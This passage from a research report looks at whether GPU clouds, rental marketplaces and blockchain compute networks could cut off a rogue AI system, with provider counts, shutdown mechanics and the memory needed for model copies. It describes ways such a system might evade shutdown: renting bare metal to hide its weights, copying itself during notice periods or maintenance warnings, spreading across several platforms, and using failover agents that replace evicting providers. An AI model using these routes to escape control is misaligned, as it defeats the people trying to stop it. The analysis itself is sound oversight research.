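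The same arrangement makes it easier to stop someone who is already running there. Microsoft can close the account, and CoreWeave can shut down the machines underneath it. Suppose again that each company independently recognises and acts against an unwanted customer 95 percent of the time. If the customer can choose between the two, keeping it out requires both to refuse, which has a probability of about 90 percent (0.95²). If the customer depends on both at once, either can stop the work, and the probability that at least one does is 99.75 percent (1 − 0.05²). The second figure is too high in practice, because CoreWeave may know only that Microsoft is using the machines.

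A neocloud's finances may also limit which customers it can cut off. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, four times its operating income. It could drop a suspicious small customer at almost no cost while other buyers were waiting, but closing Microsoft's account would have removed most of its 2025 revenue and, with it, the money to repay lenders. If a rogue AI system were running on GPUs rented by a very large customer, the neocloud would probably ask that customer to deal with it.

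### How many providers there are

The best public count comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that tests GPU clouds. Its *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers, up from 124 in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025, and reviewed 84 of them. Part of the increase may reflect better searching. The count includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects as well as neoclouds. SemiAnalysis gives 169 providers for the first edition, but Blocks & Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* counted only 131 companies in it.

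*How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) made a small update in April 2026, adding about a dozen names without retesting the whole market. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* lists version 2.0 as the current rating and version 3.0 as "coming soon".

Capacity is very unevenly spread among the 209 providers. SemiAnalysis says that the 84 it reviewed cover 95 percent of the market by volume, so the other 125 share 5 percent, or 0.04 percent each on average. For the first edition, SemiAnalysis had expected the 26 clouds it rated to cover 90 percent of the GPUs for rent, which suggests that adding 58 providers brought in only about another 5 percent of the market. Hyperscalers hold part of the 95 percent, but capacity is also uneven among the neoclouds. CoreWeave alone had between a fifth and a third of all neocloud compute at the end of 2025, depending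 on how much of Epoch's unlisted compute belongs to other neoclouds.

An average share of 0.04 percent is negligible for training a leading model, but not for running a copy of one. If the rental market had ten million H100-equivalents, a round number chosen for illustration, that share would be 4,000, or 500 nodes of eight H100s.

Some of the brands have no GPUs available for a new customer to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* recommends 37 providers, with one in its top tier, five in the second, 12 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Most of the other providers it reviewed either failed a basic requirement, such as offering GPUs as modern as the H100, or were unavailable for testing. The unavailable group includes companies that hadn't launched, had sold out or served only governments. A poorly rated provider can still suit a small job. Nanos and colleagues calculated that a third-tier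 neocloud costs about 15 percent more than a second-tier one for a large training run once failures and setup are included, but less than 1 percent more for serving models from single servers.

### Why there are fewer decisions than brands

Leasing to hyperscalers is only one reason 209 providers don't make 209 independent decisions. SemiAnalysis's categories include brokers and aggregators, which find customers for machines that other companies own. If an owner refuses a customer, a broker that depends on that owner can't serve the customer either, whatever its own policy. The names that Nanos and colleagues added in April include Moonlite, which they describe as a "reseller/operator", and Vessl, a Korean marketplace.

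Nebius has also begun to separate ownership from operation through what it calls its asset-light model, in which partners pay for the computing capacity and Nebius provides the design and the cloud platform. If Nebius also runs the customer accounts, one company decides whether to serve or refuse customers on several owners' machines. Sharing software connects providers less closely. FPT Smart Cloud, a Vietnamese provider, uses Nebius's scheduling software, but that alone doesn't give Nebius the power to close an FPT customer's account.

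Some providers also share landlords. Core42, a cloud company from the United Arab Emirates, runs 70 megawatts of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, at a site it gets through the data-centre company TeraWulf. CoreWeave rents from many landlords. A landlord that leases to two neoclouds could cut the power to both, but it would normally have no way to single out one end customer.

The most widely shared dependency is on Nvidia. CoreWeave told investors that all its GPUs came from Nvidia, as its customer contracts required. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave and rents capacity from it, and it owns 9.3 percent of Nebius, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre y dispara su previsión* (2026). CoreWeave's Intrator expects customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027. AMD offers an alternative, but Nanos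 and colleagues found that providers with both companies' chips ran a much worse service on AMD's. Nvidia can therefore influence which neoclouds grow, but not what runs on the chips it has already sold them.

### Where providers do decide separately

The smaller clouds are still separate actors, and many of them answer to different governments. Core42 belongs to G42, an Emirati group whose backers include the investment company MGX, and its compliance rules stop anyone outside the UAE from renting GPUs at its sites there. A provider can therefore exclude a whole class of customers when it has reason to. But an American request to close an account at one of those sites would concern a local customer of an Emirati company, and the UAE's government might have its own view.

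SemiAnalysis's list also includes SK Telecom, a Korean telecom operator; BytePlus, a division of the Chinese company ByteDance; and Tatra Supercompute in Slovakia. Brookfield now owns the London and Dallas machines of Ori, a neocloud whose backers included Saudi Aramco, and runs the business as Radiant. Even a company with one headquarters may face several legal systems. By September 2026, CoreWeave had more than 1.3 gigawatts under contract outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. Local courts and police could act against those data centers directly, and a US government order would apply to them through CoreWeave, the American company that runs them.

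Each provider also has its own contracts and its own staff to read abuse reports. Nanos and colleagues found that second-tier neoclouds typically include round-the-clock support with direct access to engineers, while third-tier ones usually don't. They were testing technical support, but a provider without engineers on duty at night will presumably also be slower to investigate an account.

Commercial pressure does little to make customer checks more uniform. The criteria SemiAnalysis sent to providers in August 2025 cover security audits, network isolation, software updates and ease of joining and leaving the service. They don't cover how a provider verifies customers' identities or responds to reports of abuse, so a neocloud could earn SemiAnalysis's top rating even with lax customer checks.

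### Stopping a customer on rented machines

How precisely a neocloud can stop a customer depends on what the customer rents. A customer who rents whole machines, known as bare metal, controls the operating system and can change its passwords. The neocloud usually still controls the systems around it. These servers have a small separate computer for remote management, which can switch off the main machine even when its operating system rejects commands. The neocloud can also block the machine's network connection, and data centre staff can pull the cables. The neocloud can do all of this without the customer's cooperation, but it can't see what work the machine is doing.

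Cutting off an AI system's compute is similar to what providers already do when hardware fails. Well-run clouds monitor their machines automatically, take a failing one out of service and replace it with a spare. When Nanos and colleagues simulated failures on Amazon's managed training service, the system detected them in under two minutes and replaced the machines in under 20 minutes. A similar test at Ori triggered no alert or replacement in 18 hours. Ori's staff could still have switched a machine off by hand, but a provider with so little automatic monitoring seems less likely to notice unusual activity.

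Many customers rent a managed cluster instead. The neocloud then runs the scheduling software, usually Kubernetes or Slurm, which assigns each job to a machine. Whoever administers that software can cancel one job or remove one user without stopping the rest of the cluster. They can also see how long jobs run and how heavily they use the GPUs, though this doesn't necessarily reveal what the model is doing.

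A neocloud has the most precise control when it runs the model itself. Nebius's Token Factory and CoreWeave's inference service let customers send requests to a model without managing the machines, and the provider can cut off one customer by cancelling an access key. If the provider loaded the model from its own catalogue, it also knows which model is running, which largely removes the difficulty Heim and colleagues saw in stopping a particular model. A rogue AI system that needed to run its own weights would have good reason to rent bare metal instead.

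To stop one account cleanly, a provider must also keep its customers properly separated. Nanos and colleagues found that both FPT and Ori had misconfigured the network keys meant to do this, and at FPT they could see every other customer's connections. That visibility alone doesn't give access to other customers' machines, but a capable intruder on such a network would have a better chance of spreading to them before the provider closed the original account.

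When a neocloud leases bare metal to a hyperscaler, the two companies split these powers. The neocloud can switch off the server, but the hyperscaler assigns the users and may move a job to another machine within minutes. To stop one user without cutting off everyone else on the hardware, the neocloud would have to persuade the hyperscaler to close that user's account.

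## Who can cut off a renter on a GPU rental marketplace?

A rental marketplace splits control of a machine much as a neocloud's lease to a hyperscaler does, with one company running the customer accounts and someone else owning the hardware. On a marketplace, the owner can be anyone from a data-centre company to a person with one gaming PC. The platform company can cut off a renter on all of these machines at once, while an owner can do so only on their own machine and may not know who is renting it.

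### One rental on Vast.ai, from start to finish

To list a machine on Vast.ai, its owner, called a host, opens a hosting account, accepts a hosting agreement, and installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software. Hosts also verify their identity, according to Vast.ai's recruiting page, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then publishes an offer that sets a price, an end date and the minimum number of GPUs per rental. If the machine is in a data centre, the data centre's operator knows the host as a tenant but normally has no dealings with the renters.

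Vast.ai checks owners more thoroughly if they want its data-centre label. According to *Datacenter Status*, part of its documentation, they must provide proof that a registered business owns the equipment, identity documents for the people behind the business, the address of the facility, and a contract or invoice that links the business to it. Vast.ai also records the source of the business's funds, as *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* explains. But Vast.ai tells prospective hosts in *For Neoclouds* that fewer than 10 percent of hosts have this label. Other machines can earn a "verified" mark by passing automated tests of speed and reliability, described in *Verification Stages*, but these tests don't check the owner's identity.

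Next, a renter opens an account and buys at least $5 of credit by card or cryptocurrency. The renter accepts Vast.ai's terms of service, which the company's *Data Processing Agreement* supplements, and makes a separate rental contract with the host for each machine. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company collect the renter's name, contact details, payment information and IP address. Renters can withhold much of this, but they may lose access to some features. Vast.ai may compare accounts to find people who use several identities, and it may give information to a law enforcement agency that asks for cooperation, even without a court order.

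When the renter accepts an offer, the price, hardware and end date are fixed, and Vast.ai's software starts a container on the owner's machine. A container is a sealed-off environment that shares the machine's operating system, so several renters can use different GPUs in one machine without seeing each other's files. The renter then connects directly to the machine over the internet. The data centre or the owner's internet provider can see the connection's source address and how much traffic it carries, but encryption hides the content.

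The machine's owner administers its operating system, so can usually look inside the containers running on it. Vast.ai requires owners to isolate and protect renters' data, but its *Security FAQ* advises renters to encrypt anything sensitive and to keep credentials out of their containers. An owner might therefore discover what a renter is running without learning who the renter is. Vast.ai has no established way for an owner to message a renter.

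While a container runs, Vast.ai charges for the GPUs by the second and updates the renter's balance every few seconds. According to *Billing*, when the balance reaches zero, Vast.ai automatically stops all the renter's containers and detaches them from their GPUs. If the renter has no saved card, Vast.ai later deletes the containers and their data. The machines' owners take no part in this. *Vast.ai Documentation* describes how commands to stop or restart a container go through Vast.ai's system, which executes them on the owner's machine. Vast.ai could presumably use the same mechanism to stop the containers of a renter it suspects of running a rogue AI system, however many owners' machines the renter is using.

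After Vast.ai stops a renter's containers for non-payment, the renter can still copy data off the machine. That is fair to somebody whose card has expired, but it would also let the operator of a rogue AI system retrieve its weights. To contain the system, Vast.ai would have to block copying when it stopped the containers.

An owner can also stop a rental by switching off the machine, but this cuts off every renter on it. It breaks the owner's contracts, which run until their end dates even if the owner withdraws the offer, and lowers the machine's reliability score, which renters use to choose between offers. Owners can schedule maintenance instead, but Vast.ai then tells renters to save their work, and a rogue AI system could use the warning to copy itself elsewhere. The data centre can cut the power or the network connection, which also cuts off everyone using the machine.

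The rental ends when the renter deletes the container or the contract expires. Vast.ai then clears the renter's data from the disk, but only while the machine is online. If an owner switches off the machine in an emergency, the work stops at once but the files stay on the disk. Investigators might want them as evidence, and they could include a complete copy of the model.

### How other platforms divide the same powers

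Runpod, which rents out its partners' GPUs, can end a customer's access "at any time without cause upon notice". This wording comes from its March 2026 terms, as recorded in *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Runpod can therefore act on a suspicion about an AI system's behaviour without proving that the customer broke a rule. ConductAtlas also records that the terms ban customers from uploading viruses and other material that disrupts the service, and that a customer whose account Runpod has closed or suspended may not open another in their own name or anyone else's. Runpod can close a second account under this rule, but it has to recognise the customer first. The most recent change to the terms, which ConductAtlas dates to October 2026, affected only the company's contact address.

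Runpod appears to know more about its hardware suppliers than Vast.ai does. Partners in its Secure Cloud must install at least 100 kilowatts of equipment, and Runpod examines their finances and past performance before accepting them. At the 1,472 watts per GPU that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave's 2024 expansion, 100 kilowatts supports about 68 GPUs, or eight nodes. Vast.ai asks for five servers from hosts who want its data-centre label and accepts other hosts with a single machine. Runpod has also had smaller hosts in its Community Cloud. In documentation it has since revised, Runpod required all of them to pass a know-your-customer check and said that existing hosts could continue.

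TensorDock, another marketplace, gives owners less freedom to investigate. Under its *Terms of Service*, renters deal with the platform, and owners have a separate agreement. Its *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024) applies the same rules on prohibited conduct to both groups, but its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* forbids owners to access a customer's data or services without the platform's written consent. This restriction protects ordinary customers' privacy, but it also means that an owner who notices suspicious network traffic has to take the matter to TensorDock before looking further.

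Nvidia has designed a platform on which the GPU owner learns who the customer is. Under NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, a customer at first sees only the technical specifications, region and available capacity, and a cloud company sees only the request. Once the cloud company accepts, Nvidia reveals each to the other so that they can agree a contract. The cloud company can then run its own checks on the customer, and it knows whose work it would stop by closing the account.

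Some marketplaces, such as dstack, sell capacity from other cloud companies. dstack can terminate its customers' accounts, and the cloud company that supplies the machines can also switch them off, but it may know only that dstack is using them.

### How much hardware the marketplaces have

Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs and hundreds of hosts. If both numbers are right, the average host has more than 20 GPUs, so businesses must supply a good share of the machines. Vast.ai compiles current and past supply figures for each type of GPU, but only hosts can see them, according to *Market Metrics*. The public therefore can't tell how many of the GPUs are data-centre models and how many are gaming cards. People can't work this out from the share of hosts with the data-centre label either, because those hosts tend to have more machines than the others, and hosts without the label can also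 own data-centre GPUs.

If every GPU on Vast.ai matched an H100, the marketplace would have 20,000 H100-equivalents. If only one in ten were as fast as an H100 and the rest were RTX 4090s, popular gaming cards that perform about a third as many 8-bit operations per second, the total would be about 8,000. Both mixes are hypothetical, but even the higher total is only about 1 percent of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025. Vast.ai could not replace a large provider for a service with many users, but it has more than enough hardware to run individual copies of many models.

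Much of this hardware is already in use at any given time. In *For Neoclouds*, Vast.ai quotes a European host who said that only one eight-GPU H200 node with the data-centre label was available on the platform in Europe. The quotation is undated and may exaggerate the shortage, because Vast.ai uses it to persuade other companies to list their machines. The platform's standard design also suits small jobs better than large ones. *Vast.ai*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, found that renters get single containers, which rules out the usual software for running one job across several machines. Customers can request clusters, but SemiAnalysis had not been able to try one.

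Adding up the GPUs in a marketplace's listings would give far too high a total. Vast.ai, for example, lets an owner offer the same GPUs in different combinations. A machine with two GPUs can appear as two offers of one GPU and one offer of two, which add up to four GPUs. By the same pattern, an eight-GPU machine could produce 15 offers that add up to 32 GPUs. Counting only the listings on the search page would give too low a total, because the page shows a small part of more than 10,000 listings.

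A marketplace's advertised GPU total can be a poor guide to what customers can rent, as GPU.net shows. Its homepage claimed about 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, roughly six times as many GPUs as Vast.ai advertises. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that every time they tried to rent its H100 and H200 SXM machines, they got a booking error. SXM GPUs sit on a shared board with fast links between them, which large training jobs generally need. They eventually got one H100 PCIe, which fits an ordinary server slot, and a machine with two L40S cards, a less powerful type. One of the two machines had no GPU drivers.

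Other customers may have rented all the missing GPUs, or the booking system may have failed, so the errors don't prove that the GPUs were imaginary. The two machines that did start were in data centres belonging to other cloud companies, one in Montreal owned by NexGen Cloud, which also operates as Hyperstack, and one in Melbourne owned by Sharon AI. Adding GPU.net's figure of 121,000 to those companies' own totals would therefore probably count some GPUs twice. Epoch AI avoids this by counting chips by owner.

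### What a platform can't control

When it comes to cutting off a renter, a marketplace with hundreds of machine owners is more like one provider than hundreds. Vast.ai's machines are widely scattered, but a renter's access to all of them depends on an account that the company can close. Adding Vast.ai to the market therefore adds one decision about whether to refuse a customer, however many people own its machines.

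That reasoning fails if customers can reach the same machines another way. A neocloud can rent out a node directly and offer it on Vast.ai when it would otherwise be idle. Vast.ai encourages this, and lets the owner limit rentals to as little as an hour and withdraw an offer at any time. It also tells hosts that a machine will lose its verified mark if they run their own jobs on it, which seems hard to reconcile with renting out spare capacity. Even if Vast.ai enforces that rule strictly, a machine could appear on several websites until somebody rents it. If three platforms offer the same machine, an unwanted customer needs only one to accept them, and the owner may not learn that the same customer applied through all three.

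Finding the owner can also be difficult. Nanos and colleagues could see a data-centre number and a country for the machines on Vast.ai, but not the company that ran them. Their first test machine was in Czechia, and its internet address pointed to two possible operators. Offers on SF Compute, another marketplace, list the price, start time, duration, number of nodes, type of machine and the data centre's region, but not its owner. The platforms know more than their customers, though Vast.ai probably knows little about machines outside the labelled data centres. Even for those data centres, the standard of vetting is unclear, because *Datacenter Status* requires certification under ISO 27001, a security standard, while Vast.ai's application page, *Become a Certified Data Center*, treats certificates as optional.

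A platform can usually stop a renter without knowing exactly where the machine is. It needs the owner's help if the machine has gone offline with a model still on its disk, or if the owner has interfered with the hosting software, which owners install and can remove. Closing a renter's account therefore works if the owner cooperates or takes no notice, but it cannot stop an owner who wants to run the model.

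## How do blockchain compute networks work, and how large are they?

A blockchain compute network tries to rent out machines without a single company that can cut off a renter on all of them. On Akash, one of the best-documented of these networks, machine owners, called providers, rent to customers, called tenants, and software releases the payments. Computers called validators maintain the network's ledger.

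### One lease on Akash, from request to closure

A tenant writes a file that describes the containers to run, the hardware they need and the highest price the tenant will pay. The tenant then posts a request to the blockchain and puts a deposit of at least about $5 into escrow. This opens an order that lasts about five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. Providers' software detects new orders and bids automatically, usually within two minutes, and reserves the hardware while the bid is open.

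The tenant chooses a bid, which need not be the cheapest, and the blockchain records a lease with the price and both parties' addresses. The tenant sends the provider full instructions for running the containers only after the lease is recorded. These instructions go directly to the provider over an encrypted connection and never appear on the blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. The containers usually start within a minute.

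A provider agrees to host a tenant before seeing the full details of the work. It could decline to bid on requests from a blockchain address it distrusts, but a tenant can create a new address for free.

While the containers run, the escrow account pays the provider each time the ledger adds a block, about every six seconds. At one cent per block, the tenant pays $6 an hour, so a $5 deposit lasts 50 minutes. When the deposit runs out, the lease ends and the containers stop immediately. The tenant can also close the lease at any time and get back the rest of the deposit.

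Providers can also close leases, and they give a reason code when they do. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four codes: an unstable workload or environment, planned decommissioning, a tenant who didn't send instructions in time, and an unspecified reason. None covers abuse. A provider that had stopped a rogue AI system would probably have to choose "unspecified", so other providers reading the ledger wouldn't learn that the system was dangerous. The tenant would get the unused deposit back and could reopen bidding with a single command.

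Until June 2026, a provider on Akash Network could close any lease immediately. An upgrade that month introduced a notice period, which Akash's *Resource Reclamation* describes. A tenant can now demand between one hour and 30 days of notice, and only providers that offer at least that much may bid. The blockchain rejects a provider's attempt to close the lease early. The notice gives a business time to move its website, but a rogue AI system could use the same time to copy itself elsewhere.

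The problem is limited because providers don't offer notice periods by default, according to Akash Network's *Reclamation*. The rule also covers only the lease recorded on the blockchain. Providers run the containers on their own clusters, and Akash acknowledges in its instructions to them that a lease can be live on the blockchain while its workload is failing. A provider could stop the workload immediately and leave the lease open until the notice period ended, though this would hurt its reputation and perhaps start a dispute over payment.

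Akash uses two tokens. Tenants pay in ACT, a non-transferable credit worth about a dollar. The system creates ACT by buying and destroying AKT, which trades on exchanges. Providers convert the ACT they earn back into AKT at the current price. Javed explains in Akash's *Q1 2026 Report* that this design keeps prices stable in dollars while demand for AKT rises with use of the network.

### How much hardware Akash has

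The best figures come from Messari, a cryptocurrency research company. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* (2026) summarises Messari's report on the first quarter of 2026. Akash averaged 58 active providers, down from 63 the quarter before. They offered an average of 334 GPUs, and tenants used 84 of them. Both GPU figures had fallen by about 57 percent in one quarter, which implies that Akash had nearly 800 GPUs at the end of 2025. Lease revenue fell by 45 percent to $253,250.

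TokenPost gives a utilisation rate of 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent. Messari may have averaged daily rates, which can give a different result from dividing one quarterly average by another. By either figure, most of the GPUs were idle.

Tenants opened 43,540 leases during the quarter, but an average of only 583 were active at once, so the average lease lasted little more than a day. It brought in less than $6. Many leases probably didn't use a GPU, because Akash also hosts websites, game servers and blockchain software.

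If each of the 334 GPUs matched an H100, Akash would have had about 0.002 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because H100-equivalents measure only speed and Epoch AI's world total leaves out gaming cards, which some of Akash's providers offer. The 334 GPUs would equal only about 110 H100s if they were all RTX 4090s, or 668 if they were all newer chips twice as fast as an H100, but Akash's share would be below 0.005 percent in either case.

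A later count suggests that Akash hadn't recovered by mid-2026. AMBCrypto counted 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs, apparently in May or June. That is a third fewer GPUs than the first-quarter average, though the two sources may not count the same thing, and a one-day figure can differ a good deal from a three-month average.

Some of the GPUs may be hard to rent. *Akash Network*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes how the reviewers tried to rent an H200 but couldn't get any H100 or H200. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". That goes too far, since tenants were paying for hundreds of active leases in early 2026, but a customer looking for a data-centre GPU at short notice could easily fail to get one.

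Akash's own account is more favourable. Javed reports that AkashML, a service that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many model providers. (Tokens here are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) That is about 20,000 tokens a second, which would be around 230 for each of the 84 GPUs in use. A data-centre GPU that handles many requests at once can manage that load. A few dozen GPUs can therefore serve a real customer base, and the volume doesn't imply that Akash has thousands of uncounted GPUs.

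Javed also celebrates that compute spending on Akash has reached $5 million since its launch. CoreWeave took in about that much every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

### The larger counts that other networks claim

io.net and Aethir, two other networks that pay outside owners for GPUs, have claimed far larger counts than Akash's. It is hard to know what to make of a number like that without knowing which machines it includes. A network might count every GPU that an owner has ever registered, the ones online today, the ones that have passed a test, or the ones that a customer is paying for. Only the last group is definitely doing a customer's work, and a refused customer needs machines that are online, working and free.

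Even for Akash, estimates of size and use differ widely. In its review of 2025, Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilisation of 60 percent. Messari's figures imply an average of fewer than 800 GPUs in the last quarter of that year, with about 25 percent in use. Akash's numbers may cover a busier part of the year or use a different definition, but anyone relying on them would have overestimated the GPUs in use that quarter by a factor of three.

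A blockchain can record that a provider and a tenant signed a lease and that money moved, but it can't verify what hardware the provider has. Providers declare that themselves, and payments for merely connecting a machine reward them for claiming hardware they don't have. According to reports in 2024, spoofed machines, meaning ordinary computers or software posing as GPUs, had inflated io.net's GPU count. Counts for io.net from that period are therefore poor evidence of how much compute its customers could rent.

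Akash recruits people with GPUs at home through a programme called Homenode, and these owners have the same temptation to misrepresent their hardware. Homenode's terms of service (2026) let the company behind it, Overclock Labs, stop paying owners whose devices misrepresent their specifications, including through spoofing or virtualisation. Overclock Labs also began work in 2026 on a system for verifying providers, according to Polkachu's *Prop 333*, a funding proposal.

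Revenue offers a rough check on how many GPUs a network claims to have. Akash's lease revenue works out to about $1.40 for each hour that a tenant used a GPU, though the true price was lower because some of that revenue came from renting ordinary processors. If another network claims 100,000 GPUs, with 25% of them rented at the same price, its customers should be paying about $75 million every three months. If they pay far less, most of the GPUs are idle, very cheap or nonexistent. The check has to use customers' payments because some networks also pay GPU owners with newly created tokens, and those payments don't measure demand.

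By this measure, at least one of Akash's peers is about as small as Akash. Livepeer, a blockchain network for processing video that now also runs AI models, collected a record $257,300 from customers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs*. Networks such as Templar need a different measure because they mainly pool machines to train a shared model rather than rent them to strangers.

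### Who could refuse a workload on Akash?

Akash has no single owner, but a tenant still depends on several groups of people, and some of them can refuse a customer.

Validators control the ledger. One validator could leave a tenant's requests out of the blocks it produces, but another would soon include them. To shut a tenant out permanently, many validators would have to act together or adopt new software that blocks the tenant's address. In March 2026, they took a week to vote on an upgrade and switched to it ten days later, which is too slow for an emergency. Polkachu's *Prop 328*, the proposal for the June upgrade, tells them to coordinate on the chat service Discord if the upgrade goes wrong. They might use this faster channel to pause the ledger during an attack, but a pause would block new leases for everybody and presumably leave existing containers running.

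These validators may soon lose that role. BlockEden.xyz's *Akash Network Ditches Cosmos SDK, Eyes Solana as New Home* reports that Akash plans to abandon its own blockchain, with a target of late 2026. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, has since announced that Akash chose Solana, a much larger blockchain. The power to exclude a transaction would then pass to Solana's validators, most of whom have no connection with Akash, though the same providers would still own the machines.

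Those providers have the most direct control, since each can decide separately to close a lease or switch off a server. If each of the 58 independently refused an unwanted tenant 95 percent of the time, all 58 would turn the tenant away only about 5 percent of the time. But a tenant who needs a particular GPU has far fewer than 58 providers to choose from, and the SemiAnalysis reviewers couldn't find one to rent them an H100. Akash is open to anyone with suitable hardware, according to Own Your Mind, a website that rates blockchain projects, so someone who wanted to help a rogue AI system could join as a provider. But that person could run the system on the same hardware without Akash.

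Homenode may add many machines without adding as many independent decision-makers. Owners connect their gaming cards through regional clusters, and Overclock Labs can close an owner's account and remove the device at its discretion, without notice. A thousand homes connected this way could resemble a rental marketplace.

Most customers probably reach Akash through Console, its main website. Users who pay by card account for more than 85 percent of spending there, according to Akash Network's *Console Split* (2026). They log in with an email address, and the site signs blockchain transactions and holds the escrow for them, so Console's operator can cut them off much as any cloud company could. Users who hold their own tokens can instead use a command-line tool or, since May 2026, a separate program called Console Air. Anyone can run their own copy of Console Air and connect it to their own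 link to the blockchain, according to Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air*. A customer blocked by Console's operator can therefore still reach the same providers, but will need AKT tokens and some technical skill.

Payment companies can also refuse customers. Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* lists cards, bank transfers and Amazon Pay, and the companies behind these methods usually know who the customer is. Someone with a crypto wallet avoids them but must still get AKT, often from an exchange that checks identities. AKT is converted to ACT automatically, with no decision about the customer. The conversion relies on prices that a program outside the blockchain fetches and submits at intervals, as Polkachu describes in the March upgrade proposal. When the system stops creating new ACT as a precaution, tenants can keep existing leases running by paying in AKT. A fault in the price feed could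 therefore delay new customers, but nobody could use it to block a particular one.

Akash's managed services are as centralised as the neoclouds' inference services, and AkashML's operator can refuse a customer's requests. The terms of a related service, AkashChat, allow the operator to review content and suspend or close accounts. OpenRouter could also stop forwarding a particular customer's requests to AkashML. These controls don't affect a tenant who leases a machine and loads their own model.

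The last group writes the software. Overclock Labs' core team develops much of the code for both the ledger and the providers, and asks the community to fund the work. The team can't impose a new version of the ledger software, because validators vote on upgrades. But many validators may not examine every change closely, and those who use a common tool can set it to download new versions automatically. If Overclock Labs proposed blocking an address during a serious incident, it would have a good chance of persuading the validators, though this would still take days or weeks.

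The same team's work in the second quarter of 2026 included confidential computing, which uses processor features to keep a machine's owner from seeing inside a customer's workload. Businesses with private data have good reason to want this. A provider could still switch the machine off, but it would be less likely to discover that it was hosting a rogue AI system.

### The case for resistance to censorship

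Supporters present Akash's lack of a central owner as a reason to use it. Reflexivity Research's *Akash Network Overview* describes Akash as meeting a demand for "censorship-resistant" infrastructure, meaning a service from which no single party can exclude a user. This is largely true for a tenant with a wallet. Even if Console refuses them, a provider evicts them and a card company declines their payment, they can still post an order that dozens of other providers will see, which renters cut off by Vast.ai cannot do.

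Writing after strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Javed also argues that machines in homes in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if a data centre in the Middle East were hit. The network would survive, but a particular workload might not, because each lease ties a group of containers to one provider, and those containers stop if that provider fails or refuses to run them. Akash advises tenants who need constant service to lease from several providers, set up their own load balancing and practise moving between providers.

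Software can do some of this without a person. At a hackathon in February 2026, one team built AkashGuard, an AI agent that checks a set of services every 30 seconds. When it is more than 70 percent confident in its diagnosis of a failure, it closes the lease, requests a new one, accepts a bid and waits for the replacement to start. The team designed it to repair ordinary faults, but the same steps would replace a machine whose owner had deliberately stopped the work. AkashGuard ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, so this doesn't require an especially capable AI.

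Such an agent would have found an average of 250 free GPUs on Akash in early 2026, many of which may have been gaming cards. Each GPU could in principle host a copy of a model small enough to fit on one card. A model that needs eight linked data-centre GPUs would have had few possible hosts, and perhaps none on a given day. If OpenAI lost its main providers, all of Akash's GPUs together could replace at most about one five-thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

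## What can small or scattered clusters run and train?

Whether a small cluster can run a copy of a model depends mainly on whether its GPUs have enough memory to hold the model's weights. Training is harder for small or scattered clusters because it can take hundreds or thousands of times as many GPUs and normally needs fast links between them.

### How much memory one copy needs

A computer stores each parameter as a number made up of bits, and eight bits make one byte. The weights of a model therefore take up this many bytes:

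parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 4 bits, which reduces the memory the weights take up by three quarters or half, respectively, and usually lowers the model's quality slightly.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a useful example because anyone has been able to download it since 29 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives its size as about a trillion parameters. The table uses an assumed size of 1.05 trillion and includes only the weights.

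| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100s with 80 GB each | Gaming cards with 32 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 | 66 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 33 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 | 17 |

A node of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight with 115 GB to spare. The model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results as it processes text, and these grow with the length of the text and the number of users. The examples in Mistral's documentation also use eight GPUs, according to news.at.

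We can check the formula against Mistral's previous large model. Its 675 billion parameters take up 675 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* therefore calls for a node of H200s or B200s, which have more memory, and says that a node of H100s or older A100s is enough at 4 bits. Mistral trained the model on 3,000 H200s, 375 times as many GPUs as it takes to run one copy.

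Seventeen gaming cards could also hold Mistral Large 4, but an ordinary PC has room for only one or two, so the cards would have to be spread across several machines. A smaller model such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which takes up 15.5 GB at 4 bits, fits on a single card.

Mistral Large 4 needs much less computing speed than its size suggests. It has 128 sub-networks called experts, plus one that is always in use. For each token it uses only four of the 128, so about 52 billion of its trillion parameters are active. This cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth. All the experts must still stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones. For a model like this, an old chip with plenty of memory can be more useful than its H100-equivalent rating implies.

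A rogue AI system might be a closed model, whose developer publishes neither its weights nor its size. If it had five trillion parameters, its weights would take up 2,500 GB at 4 bits. Four nodes of H100s could barely hold that, so in practice the model would need five, with fast links between them. Far fewer sellers offer five linked nodes than a single node, and Vast.ai's standard rentals don't include them.

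### Splitting one copy or running many

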